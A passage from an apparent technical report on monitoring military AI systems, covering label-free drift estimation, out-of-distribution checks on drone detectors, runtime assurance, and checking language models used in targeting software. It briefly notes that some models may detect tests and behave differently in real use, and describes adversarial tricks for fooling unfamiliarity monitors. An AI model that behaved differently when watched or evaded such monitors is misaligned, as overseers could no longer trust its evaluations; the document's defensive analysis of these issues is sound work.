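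Average thresholded confidence is less sensitive to poor calibration. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled detections are wrong. The method sets a confidence threshold, say 0.62, so that 100 of the 1,000 detections score below it. It then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of detections that score below the same threshold. If 250 of 1,000 new detections score below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 25 percent. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets.

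It did much worse on radar. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used recordings of cargo ships and steel buoys that China's Naval Aviation University made off Yantai over three days in 2022. They added a simulated target, trained each of eight detectors on one recording of about a minute, and tested it on the other 70, in which the waves differed. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true error rates, weighting mild and severe failures equally.

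| Method | Target or no target | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32 | 38 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27 | 32 |
| Optimal transport | 4 | 10 |
| Thresholded optimal transport | 2 | 6 |

Confidence-based estimates were worst when the detector was failing badly, because it remained confident in its wrong answers.

The optimal transport methods, which Zang and colleagues developed, also use the proportions of each class in the training data. They assign labels to the outputs in those proportions, choosing the assignment with the smallest total mismatch. Suppose 30 percent of the training examples were targets, but the detector now calls only 5 percent of its inputs targets, with 99 percent confidence on every input. Average confidence implies an error rate of 1 percent. Optimal transport has to assign target labels to another 25 percent of the outputs, which the detector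 classified as non-targets with 99 percent confidence, so it gives an error rate of about 25 percent.

That estimate is right only if 30 percent of the inputs are still targets. If most of the ships have left, the detector may be correct every time while the method estimates that a quarter of the detector's outputs are wrong. Assuming a constant share of targets may be reasonable for a few days at one coastal site, but target numbers can change tenfold when a unit moves.

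Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, test for good evidence that a model's accuracy has not fallen by more than an acceptable margin. They train a small second model to estimate how likely each output is to be correct, using 12 measures, most of them related to confidence. A statistical test then compares the average estimate on new data with the average on labelled test data. The result is "suitable" if the evidence is strong enough and "inconclusive" if it is not.

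Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images that a model had to sort by land use. In about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than three points, the filter never rated the model suitable. For images from outside the training distribution, it wrongly rated the model suitable about 2 percent of the time. Even when the model was at least three points more accurate on the new images, up to a fifth of results were inconclusive, so a unit that treated every inconclusive result as an alarm would waste effort on a model that was working well. Pouget and colleagues also assume that only the inputs have changed and that nobody is manipulating the data, which is a poor assumption in war.

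### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the same training data and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. An increase in disagreement is therefore a sign that the training data no longer settles the answer. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a method called D3M, for disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring. It works in three steps:

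1. Developers train a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. The average gives the model's normal answer, and random draws from the range act as alternative versions of the model.
2. They take many random batches of familiar data. For each batch, they record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the normal answers.
3. In the field, the software repeats the calculation on each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is unusually high.

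In symbols, if version k differs from the normal answer on dₖ of the m inputs in a batch, then

φ = maxₖ (dₖ / m)

alarm if φ_new ≥ the (1 − α) quantile of φ on familiar data

where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. Suppose a batch has 50 inputs, α is 10 percent, and φ was below 18 percent in nine out of ten familiar batches. If one version disagrees on 13 of 50 new inputs, φ is 26 percent and the software raises an alarm.

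Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, and kept the false alarm rate on unshifted data below 10 percent. The table shows how often D3M detected each shift.

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

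The rates for heart disease were erratic. With 50 patients, the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points, and D3M did worse with 20 patients than with 10. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's results are noisier than those of rival methods.

No method was best on every shift. With 50 inputs, a classifier trained to separate old data from new detected the heart disease shift 98 percent of the time but the photograph shift only 4 percent. A version of MMD detected the photograph shift 5 percent of the time. Both tests used a 10 percent significance level, so they did no better on the photographs than random alarms would have. The photographs differed only subtly from the training images, but the model was less accurate on them.

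D3M is also meant to avoid raising alarms when a shift does little harm to accuracy. A model trained on records from before 2018 to predict deaths among hospital patients lost little accuracy on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. When the team trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data, the model's accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected the change.

Two features of D3M would suit a small drone. It only has to run the model and draw random scores from the last layer, which takes little computing power, and it does not need the training images on board, where an enemy could capture them. However, developers must build this kind of last layer into the model from the start. A 10 percent false-alarm rate is also high for continuous use, since a monitor that tested a batch every hour would average 2.4 false alarms a day. A monitor based on disagreement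 can also miss errors because, as Zang and colleagues point out, models with the same design and training data may all make the same mistake.

### Shifts in feature attributions

A feature attribution measures how much one input feature raised or lowered a model's output. A common version, the Shapley value, is the average change in output when a feature's actual value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. The attributions φⱼ add up to the difference between this output and the average one:

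f(x) = average output + Σ φⱼ

In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) compares feature attributions on old and new data and calls a difference between them an explanation shift. A second model is trained to tell the old attributions from the new ones, as in the classifier test above.

Suppose a model's score is 2 × heat + 0 × brightness. If every image becomes brighter, a test on the inputs raises an alarm, but the attributions stay the same because brightness has no weight in the model. If average heat rises by 1, its average attribution rises by 2. Attributions can also reveal changes that cancel out in the score. If one feature starts to raise scores by 2 and another starts to lower them by 2, the scores look normal, but both features' attributions change.

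Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift is a more sensitive indicator of changes in a model's behaviour than shifts in the data alone. The method is designed for tables, such as census records, where each column keeps its meaning. In drone video, the same pixel may show a road in one frame and a roof in the next, so developers would first have to group pixels into meaningful parts.

### Adding up small changes over time

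All of these tests check one batch at a time, so they can all miss a small but lasting change. Factories handle this problem with statistical process control, which tracks measurements over time. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025), a study from the payment company American Express, uses process control to detect drift in models when labels are not available.

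A cumulative-sum chart is one of the standard tools. It first expresses each new value as a number of standard deviations from normal, zₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ, where μ is the normal average and σ the normal standard deviation. It then keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

With k = 0.5, the total Sₜ tends to fall back to zero when nothing has changed and grows only if values stay well above normal. The chart raises an alarm when Sₜ passes 5.

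Suppose 20 percent of a detector's boxes normally have low confidence, with an hourly standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| Hour | Low-confidence share | zₜ | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 20% | 0 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 26% | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| 9 | 24% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
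| 10 | 28% | 2.00 | 5.50 (alarm) |

No single hour is more than two standard deviations above normal, so a rule that flagged only extreme hours would have missed the change. The chart also suggests when the change began. The best estimate is the period just after the total was last at zero (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*), which here is hour 3. Analysts can check the log for a new model version or a change of area at that time.

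Tables from the statistics software company SAS give the average wait for an alarm with these settings.

| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | Periods until an alarm |
|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 931 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 |

A rule that raised an alarm only when one value was three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 periods to catch a rise of one standard deviation.

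The single sum detects only rises, so monitors usually run a second one for falls. The pair gives a false alarm about every 465 periods, or every 19 days with hourly values, and detects a one-standard-deviation shift in about 10 periods. A force that ran a pair for each of 50 drones flying around the clock would get about 2.6 false alarms a day, so it might raise the limit and accept slower detection.

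These waiting times assume that the values are independent and follow a normal distribution. Consecutive video frames are not independent because they show almost the same scene. One odd-looking roof can lower the confidence scores in hundreds of frames, and the chart would count each frame as new evidence. In an example from Bourazas with a lower alarm limit, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring values cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 periods to 38. Frames a fraction of a second apart may be far more strongly correlated.

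One remedy is to predict each value from the one before and chart only the prediction errors, which are roughly independent. This restores the false-alarm rate but makes detection slower, because the predictions soon adapt to a lasting change. With a correlation of 0.5, a one-standard-deviation shift would take nearly 30 periods to detect instead of 10. Hourly averages are less correlated than frames and closer to a normal distribution, but the same weather can still affect several hours in a row.

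### Harmless alarms and missed failures

A statistical test checks whether the data has changed, and with large batches even trivial changes are significant. With 100,000 scores in each batch, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm when the gap between the batches' cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.006, so a gap of one percentage point is enough. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, cites reports from practitioners that many shifts are harmless and that tests comparing two batches raise so many alarms that engineers ignore them.

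Harmful changes can also be too small for a test to detect. Suppose tanks make up 1 percent of a detector's candidates and the enemy puts a new cover on 5 percent of the tanks. Only 5 candidates in 10,000 look different, which has almost no effect on the average of any feature or score. According to the survey, failures often affect small groups of inputs and do not show in overall figures. Running separate tests for each area and type of target helps, but it produces more false alarms.

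Even a real and harmful shift can mislead analysts who misjudge its cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, or because a software fault replaces their activity with zeros. The team estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, in two ways. One reweights old labelled records to match the new data. The other pairs new records with old ones and reuses the old labels, which assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

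| True cause | Assume no change | Reweight old records | Reuse old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause, but for the other it was worse than assuming nothing had changed. When both causes were present, neither method helped. Similarly, a drone's images may darken because winter has arrived or because its lens is dirty, so analysts need to find the cause before they trust an estimate.

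### What no label-free test can detect

Garg and colleagues proved that unlabelled data is not enough to determine a model's accuracy unless something is known about how the data has shifted. This holds even with unlimited data, because the same images are consistent with more than one set of correct labels.

Suppose 500 of every 1,000 candidates used to be real vehicles. The detector drew boxes around 600 of the candidates, and 450 of those boxes were correct, so its precision was 75 percent. It now draws 420 boxes per 1,000 candidates. If a candidate with a given appearance is as likely to be a vehicle as before, 315 of the boxes are correct and precision is still 75 percent. But if vehicles look the same as before and only 200 of the 1,000 candidates are now real, the detector also draws 420 boxes, of which 180 are correct, and precision is 43 percent. The images and scores are identical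 in both cases, so analysts need outside knowledge, such as reports that the enemy has withdrawn, to choose between them.

A change in what the inputs mean is even harder to detect, because it may not show up in the data. When fighters switch to the white pickup trucks that civilians drive, the model still labels the trucks civilian. Its confidence, internal features and attributions do not change, and alternative versions of the model agree as often as before. None of the tests described here would detect the problem, even if most of the labels were now false. They would also miss a decoy good enough to match real tanks in the reference data. Only evidence from outside the model can expose such errors, so analysts have to keep checking a random sample of outputs against the truth, even when the tests detect no drift.

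## Checking each input at run time

Tests on batches of data raise an alarm only after the model has processed the whole batch, but an operator looking at a single output needs to know immediately whether to trust it. Software on the platform can help by checking each input as it arrives. It scores how unfamiliar the input is and, if the score passes a threshold, might withhold the model's output, show a warning, ask an operator to decide or switch to a simpler mode.

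Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data the model was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates two kinds with a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The software should give a warning in both cases, but only the rare European sign shows a gap in the training data that developers need to fill.

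### Five scores and what they cost

An image classifier usually turns an image into a list of numbers called features, h, and then into one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits, z, into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest measure of unfamiliarity uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its top answer:

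softmax score = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) credits this baseline to Hendrycks and Gimpel and explains that a well-trained network tends to be more confident on familiar images. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 9, 4 and 2 give the same top probability, 99.2 percent, as logits of 5, 0 and −2.

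Energy also takes account of how large the logits are:

energy = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The first set of logits has an energy of −9.0 and the second −5.0. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so the energy score separates two images that have the same softmax score.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features. It measures how far they are from the nearest class average, relative to their normal spread:

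distance² = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average of the features for class k in the training data, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. A gap of 4 units in the first feature adds 16 to the squared distance, but the same gap in the second adds only 1.

Nearest-neighbour distance compares the input with stored training examples:

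distance = ‖h − h₍ₘ₎‖

where h₍ₘ₎ is the m-th closest example. This score does not assume that each class forms one compact cluster, which helps if trucks look very different from the front and the side.

Ensemble disagreement needs several separately trained models:

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the most common answer) / (number of models)

If three of five models answer "truck", disagreement is 0.4.

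The table lists the estimated extra memory and computation each score needs with ResNet-18, a small standard network with 512 features. The network takes up about 47 MB and needs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image. The estimates are for 10 classes, 50,000 stored examples and an ensemble of five.

| Score | Extra memory | Extra multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or energy | Almost none | Almost none |
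| Mahalanobis distance | 1 MB | 0.3 million |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 102 MB | 26 million |
| Ensemble disagreement | 187 MB | 7.2 billion |

An object detector has to score each candidate separately. With 100 candidates in a frame, the nearest-neighbour search would need 2.6 billion multiplications, more than ResNet-18 needs for an image. Developers can store fewer examples, but this makes the score less precise. An ensemble usually needs too much computation for a small drone unless its members share most of their layers.

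### Results on aerial images

In their November 2026 study of drone imagery, Almansour and Tonguz evaluated both single-image scores and batch tests. The results below are for their ResNet-18 model, whose accuracy fell from 98 percent on familiar aerial scenes to 84 percent on a second, shifted collection.

The table gives two measures of how well each score separates the collections. AUROC is the chance that a random shifted image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The next column gives FPR95, usually defined as the share of shifted images that pass the check when the threshold lets 95 percent of familiar images pass.

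| Score | AUROC | Shifted images that pass | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.72 | 83% | 0.25 ms |
| Largest logit | 0.73 | 83% | 0.15 ms |
| ReAct (limits extreme features) | 0.73 | 84% | 0.69 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 85% | 3.7 ms |

A threshold that flags 5 percent of familiar images would flag only about 17 percent of shifted ones. The batch tests did much better, and the best of them reliably detected the same shift from 16 images.

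The low rate is partly reasonable, because the model still classified most of the shifted images correctly. These measures show whether a score separates images from different collections, not whether it picks out the images the model got wrong.

In Almansour and Tonguz's tests, Mahalanobis distance took 15 times as long as softmax, although it needs very little arithmetic compared with the model itself, so developers have to time the actual software. Scoring 100 candidates one after another, at 3.7 milliseconds each, would take 0.37 seconds. The tests used a data-centre processor, and a drone's computer may well be slower.

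### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better score would produce mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are novel, and the check catches 95 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest:

true alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Only about one alarm in 54 is real. If the drone checks one input a second, its operator gets an alarm every 20 seconds for almost three hours and has good reason to start ignoring them.

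A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more novel inputs. The catch rates in this table are assumptions, since the real trade-off depends on the score and the data.

| Familiar inputs flagged | Novel inputs caught | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 80% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 4 | 10 | 29% |

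The same check is far more useful just after a move to a new theatre. If half of the 10,000 inputs are novel, the first threshold gives 4,750 true alarms and 250 false ones. Operators therefore need to know roughly how common novel inputs are before they can interpret an alarm.

### Vehicles that resemble known ones

Catch rates as high as 95 percent are realistic mainly for inputs that look nothing like the training data. An enemy's new vehicles will usually look a lot like its old ones. Li, Huang and Guan (2026), in *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection*, measured the difference with ordinary photographs of aircraft. They trained models on 90 types of aircraft and set each threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images. They tested the models on unrelated objects, such as birds and cars, and on aircraft types the models had never seen.

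| Score | Unrelated objects caught | Unseen aircraft types caught |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 71% | 21% |
| Energy | 83% | 20% |
| ViM (combines logits and features) | 100% | 7% |

The score that detected unrelated objects perfectly was the worst at detecting unseen aircraft. The best method, which was also trained on unrelated images, caught only 31 percent of unseen aircraft types. A developer who tested a military classifier on pictures of birds would badly overestimate how well it could flag a new fighter jet.

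Results on thermal images look better, but they depend on distance. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022), Safaei, VS and colleagues, including researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, trained a classifier on five types of vehicle and tested it on those five and three others. On thermal images, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.94 at 1,000 metres and 0.86 at 3,000 metres. The team cropped each vehicle out of the image using its known position, whereas a fielded system would first have to find the vehicle.

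The result on radar images depended heavily on which vehicles were unknown. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, used a public collection of radar images of ten types of vehicle, most of them military. They trained a classifier on five types, treated the other five as unknown, and then swapped the two groups. The table shows their results for Mahalanobis distance, with each class's threshold set to the highest score in its training data.

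| Known vehicles | Training images | AUROC | Known vehicles accepted | Unknown vehicles caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1,784 | 0.93 | 99% | 9% |
| First group | 448 | 0.91 | 85% | 80% |
| First group | 180 | 0.85 | 2% | 100% |
| Second group | 473 | 0.45 | 86% | 9% |

With the groups swapped, the score was slightly worse than guessing. In the first three rows, AUROC changed little, but the same rule for setting the threshold went from missing almost every unknown vehicle to rejecting almost every known one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a fielded system has to use one. Engineers have to choose that threshold from familiar data because they have no sample of the unfamiliar inputs the system will encounter, so they should at least check it on known vehicles kept out of training.

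### Objects that never receive a score

The software can compute the scores above only for objects that the detector has drawn a box around. A detector learns to ignore anything outside its classes, so it may draw no box around a new type of missile launcher.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured this with detectors trained on everyday photographs and driving scenes. The detectors and scores together correctly identified about 14 percent of unknown objects that resembled known ones. For the least similar objects, the figure was between 3 and 9 percent, depending on the type of score, and the detectors ignored most of the rest. Unknown objects that resembled known ones were easier to find, but the detectors also mistook them for known objects more often.

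Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would give the software more candidates to check but also produce more false alarms. A low alarm count therefore cannot show that an area contains nothing new.

### Inputs designed to deceive

An enemy can try to make a strange object look familiar. A good decoy does this without any computing, because its features are close to those of the real vehicle. An attacker who knows the model can also search for small changes to an image that lower the unfamiliarity score. If s is the score and the attacker changes each pixel value xᵢ by at most ε, then

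largest change in s ≈ ε Σ |∂s/∂xᵢ|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Suppose each can change by 1/255 of its full range, too little for a person to see, and the average sensitivity is 0.01. The changes could then shift the score by almost 6, more than the gap of 4 between the two energies in the earlier example. The formula is only an approximation, and an enemy on the ground would have to produce the effect with paint or printed patterns instead of editing pixels. *HALO* (2025), a paper on making these checks more robust, cites another whose title begins "Your out-of-distribution detection method is not robust!"

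*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies such attacks as errors on familiar inputs. A check that looks only for unusual images may therefore miss them, but one that examines the model's internal features is more likely to catch them.

An enemy could also set off alarms on purpose. If strange paint on a truck makes the software withhold its output, the paint protects the truck even when the model would have recognised it. An enemy could easily drive away a drone that flies home after every alarm.

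### Whether rejecting inputs removes errors

Commanders care less about whether an input is unusual than about whether the output is wrong. Dario and colleagues tested this with a small model that finds runways in simulated images from landing aircraft. They combined three checks:

- The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the limits of a normal approach.
- The second looked for unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges in the image.
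- The third compared the model's logits with their normal ranges for correct detections.

| Checks | Errors caught | Images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Position and angle | 23% | 21% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Logits | 20% | 11% | 18% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 18% |

The last column, calculated from their results, shows that the checks helped less than the number of caught errors suggests. The three together caught almost half the errors, but mainly because they rejected 41 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. The logit check alone rejected far fewer images, and the model was about as reliable on the remaining images as it was with all three checks.

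The image-property check rejected many more images in simulated fog. In medium fog, it caught 76 percent of the model's errors but also rejected 79 percent of the images that the model got right. Dario and colleagues deliberately used a simple check, and better ones may do more. Still, developers should compare any check with random rejection before they credit it with making a system safer.

### Runtime assurance

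US guidance treats such checks as part of a broader method called runtime assurance. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense describes software that continuously monitors a system, detects anomalies and responds to them. This software acts as a "wrapper" around the autonomous software and can take control to bring the system to a safe condition. The wrapper is deterministic, meaning it always responds the same way to the same conditions. Its responses range from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or a safe shutdown.

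If an AI model were steering a test drone, the wrapper could check the drone's height, speed and distance from the edge of the range, and switch to a simple autopilot if any of these passed a limit. These checks would not depend on how the model works, so testers could keep the same wrapper when they changed the model. An unfamiliarity score could also trigger the switch, but it is harder to verify than a height limit.

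The guidebook presents the method mainly as a way to test systems safely, but also allows for monitoring after deployment. It warns that the wrapper adds complexity, uses computing power and needs its own testing. The boundary between safe and unsafe conditions is also hard to define. A height limit is easy to write, but nobody can write a similar rule for every image that might cause a detector to make an error.

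### When stopping is also dangerous

The guidebook's description of runtime assurance does not cover situations where shutting down or pausing would be dangerous. A drone on a test range can usually land, but if a missile-warning system stops issuing warnings in combat because an input looks unusual, the crew could be killed.

One way to choose the response is to compare expected costs. If q is the chance that the output is wrong after an alarm, the software should withhold it when

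q × cost of acting on a wrong output > (1 − q) × cost of withholding a correct one

Suppose q, the probability that a detection is wrong, is 20 percent. For a drone that proposes targets, a strike on the wrong vehicle might count as a loss of 100 units and a missed chance as a loss of 5. The expected loss is 20 for acting and 4 for withholding, so the drone should withhold. For a helicopter that releases flares when it detects a missile, a wasted flare might count as a loss of 1 unit and a missed missile as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is then 0.2 for releasing the flares and 800 for withholding them, so the helicopter should release them despite the alarm.

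In some situations, acting on a model's output and waiting are both dangerous. If a ship's model identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile but the input looks unfamiliar, the crew might destroy an airliner by firing or lose the ship by waiting. Commanders and designers have to agree on the response in advance. It might include checking a second sensor, sending a radio warning or changing course while the crew decides.

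A fallback also has to work under the conditions that trigger it. Asking an operator is useless if jamming has cut the link, so the drone needs another default if no answer comes. Switching from a camera to radar helps only if the radar is working. The software also should not react drastically to a single frame. If 5 percent of familiar frames cause alarms and the frames are independent, a drone has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 60 frames without an alarm. Requiring alarms on 8 of the last 10 frames before reacting would prevent most unnecessary reactions, but at one frame a second it would delay the response by at least 7 seconds.

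### Counting alarms across a fleet

Alarms that are too unreliable to act on individually can still reveal a shift when analysts count them. In the aerial-image study, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of familiar images flagged about 17 percent of shifted ones. In 100 independent images, analysts would expect 5 alarms under familiar conditions and about 17 after the shift. If they investigated whenever the count reached 10, they would detect the shift about 98 percent of the time, and when conditions had not changed, they would investigate needlessly about 3 percent of the time.

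Alarm counts are also small enough to send over a weak radio link. As with falling accuracy, a rise in alarms on only one drone suggests a problem with its sensor, while a rise across all drones in one valley suggests weather, terrain or a new enemy disguise. If only drones with a new model version are affected, the threshold may only need resetting, because retraining changes the features and logits used to compute the score.

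Counting alarms does not help detect rare novel inputs. Ten novel inputs among 10,000 would raise the expected number of alarms from 500 to 509, well within normal variation. Analysts would have to look at the flagged images to find the novel ones.

The software must also keep its threshold fixed between planned updates. If it adjusts the threshold automatically to hold alarms at 5 percent, operators get fewer interruptions, but the alarm rate stays the same however much the data changes. Logging the raw scores avoids this problem because analysts can apply the old threshold to them later.

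## Monitoring language models in military decision software

Detectors and classifiers perform narrow tasks, such as identifying whether part of an image contains a vehicle. US forces now also use large language models, which generate text in response to almost any request, and that text is much harder to check than the output of a detector or classifier.

Until 2026 the main language model on classified networks was Claude, made by Anthropic. US Central Command used it through Maven Smart System, Palantir's software that combines Project Maven's detections with other intelligence for targeting and planning. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. It also did more routine work, such as summarising dense reports for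 analysts, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, compared Claude to a chatbot on top of existing software, with no means of firing a weapon. An error would therefore do harm only if a person acted on it. Many people could do so. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Not all of them necessarily use a language model.

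### Why methods for detectors fit badly

Precision and recall have no clear meaning for a language model's summaries and plans. They work for an object detector because each box it draws around a vehicle is either right or wrong. A summary might make 20 statements, of which 18 are right, one is wrong and one is misleading, and it might leave out the most important fact. If a planner asks for three ways to cut a supply route, there is no single right answer, and experienced officers may disagree about which plan is best.

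Statistical tests on the inputs also work poorly. Requests change whenever a new headquarters joins or a new mission starts, so a test that compares them with last month's would raise alarms constantly. Confidence scores are hard to interpret because a language model assigns probabilities to words, not facts. If it is equally likely to write "The convoy left at dawn" and "At dawn the convoy left", neither sentence can have a probability above 50 percent, even if the model always gives the same time.

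A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that anything has changed. Parts of the system other than the model can also change. The software typically adds hidden instructions and database records to each request, and any of these can change while the screen looks the same.

| What changes | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | A developer asks for shorter answers | Warnings about weak evidence disappear |
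| Connected data | A feed of reports stops updating | Fluent summaries of old information |
| Model | The office in charge installs a new version | New kinds of error |
| Users | Staff start using a summary tool to write plans | Lower accuracy on a harder task |

Vendors are unlikely to make hidden changes to models on classified networks. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the government conceded in court that it had no evidence Anthropic could update its model on Pentagon systems without consent, although an audit was under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

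Versions of a model that share a name can behave differently. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the general commercial model instead of the government version. A useful log therefore needs to include the exact model version, the hidden instructions and the retrieved records, as well as the request and the answer.

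### Five ways to check the output

Testers can write a fixed set of questions with known answers and rerun it every week. Suppose a model always gets 160 of 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its score will average 170 and fall to 163 or below about once in 800 runs, so a score of 163 is strong evidence of a change. With 200 fresh questions each week, a score that low would occur by chance about one week in ten.

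Testers can run the same questions on stored documents and on live data. If only the live score falls, the fault is probably in the data connection, although someone has to keep the correct answers for the live data up to date. Neither test covers requests that nobody thought to include. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

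Scores also depend heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a public test on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and, when asked about things that do not exist, invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. HalluLens dates from 2025 and tests recall of training data, so these rates may not apply to a newer model summarising documents supplied to it. A force would therefore need a test built from its own tasks.

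Citation checks compare a model's statements with its source records. If the model has to cite a record for every statement, software can check that the record exists, and a person or a second model can check that it supports the statement. If the records support 19 of the 20 statements in a summary about a building, the summary scores 95 percent. But the check would not reveal whether the model left out a report that a clinic moved in last month. It would also pass an accurate summary of a false report.

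Expert reviewers can notice such omissions if they read the source records, but at 15 minutes per answer, checking a random sample of 200 answers a day takes 50 hours of work. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, the day's estimate of the error rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. But if the 200 answers are split equally among 20 types of task, each type gets only ten checks, and a type with a 20 percent error rate would show no errors on about one day in nine.

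Reviewers may also disagree, so a force should have two people judge some of the same answers and correct for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each accept 90 percent of plans, they would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 85 percent, κ is only 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The acceptance rate would then be weak evidence of the plans' quality.

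Edit and rejection rates take almost no effort to collect, but they don't distinguish errors from matters of style. In this example, each edit or error affects a different draft.

| Per 100 drafts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Edits for style | 30 | 10 |
| Factual errors | 12 | 20 |
| Factual errors that users correct | 10 | 5 |
| All edited drafts | 40 | 15 |
| Factual errors that remain | 2 | 15 |

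The new model writes better, so users read its drafts less critically. The edit rate falls by more than half while the number of remaining errors rises from 2 to 15. Asking users for ratings does not solve the problem. A participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

The fifth method is to give the old and new models the same stored requests and have experts judge, say, 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

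| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 320 | 15 |
| Old model wrong | 35 | 30 |

The new model is right on 355 of the 400 requests and the old one on 335. Only the new model is right on 35 requests, and only the old one is right on 15. Equally good models would produce a split this uneven less than 1 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. However, 15 of the new model's 45 errors are on requests that the old model handled correctly, and users have had no reason to double-check those. The comparison may also favour the old model, because users learned to phrase their requests in ways that suited it.

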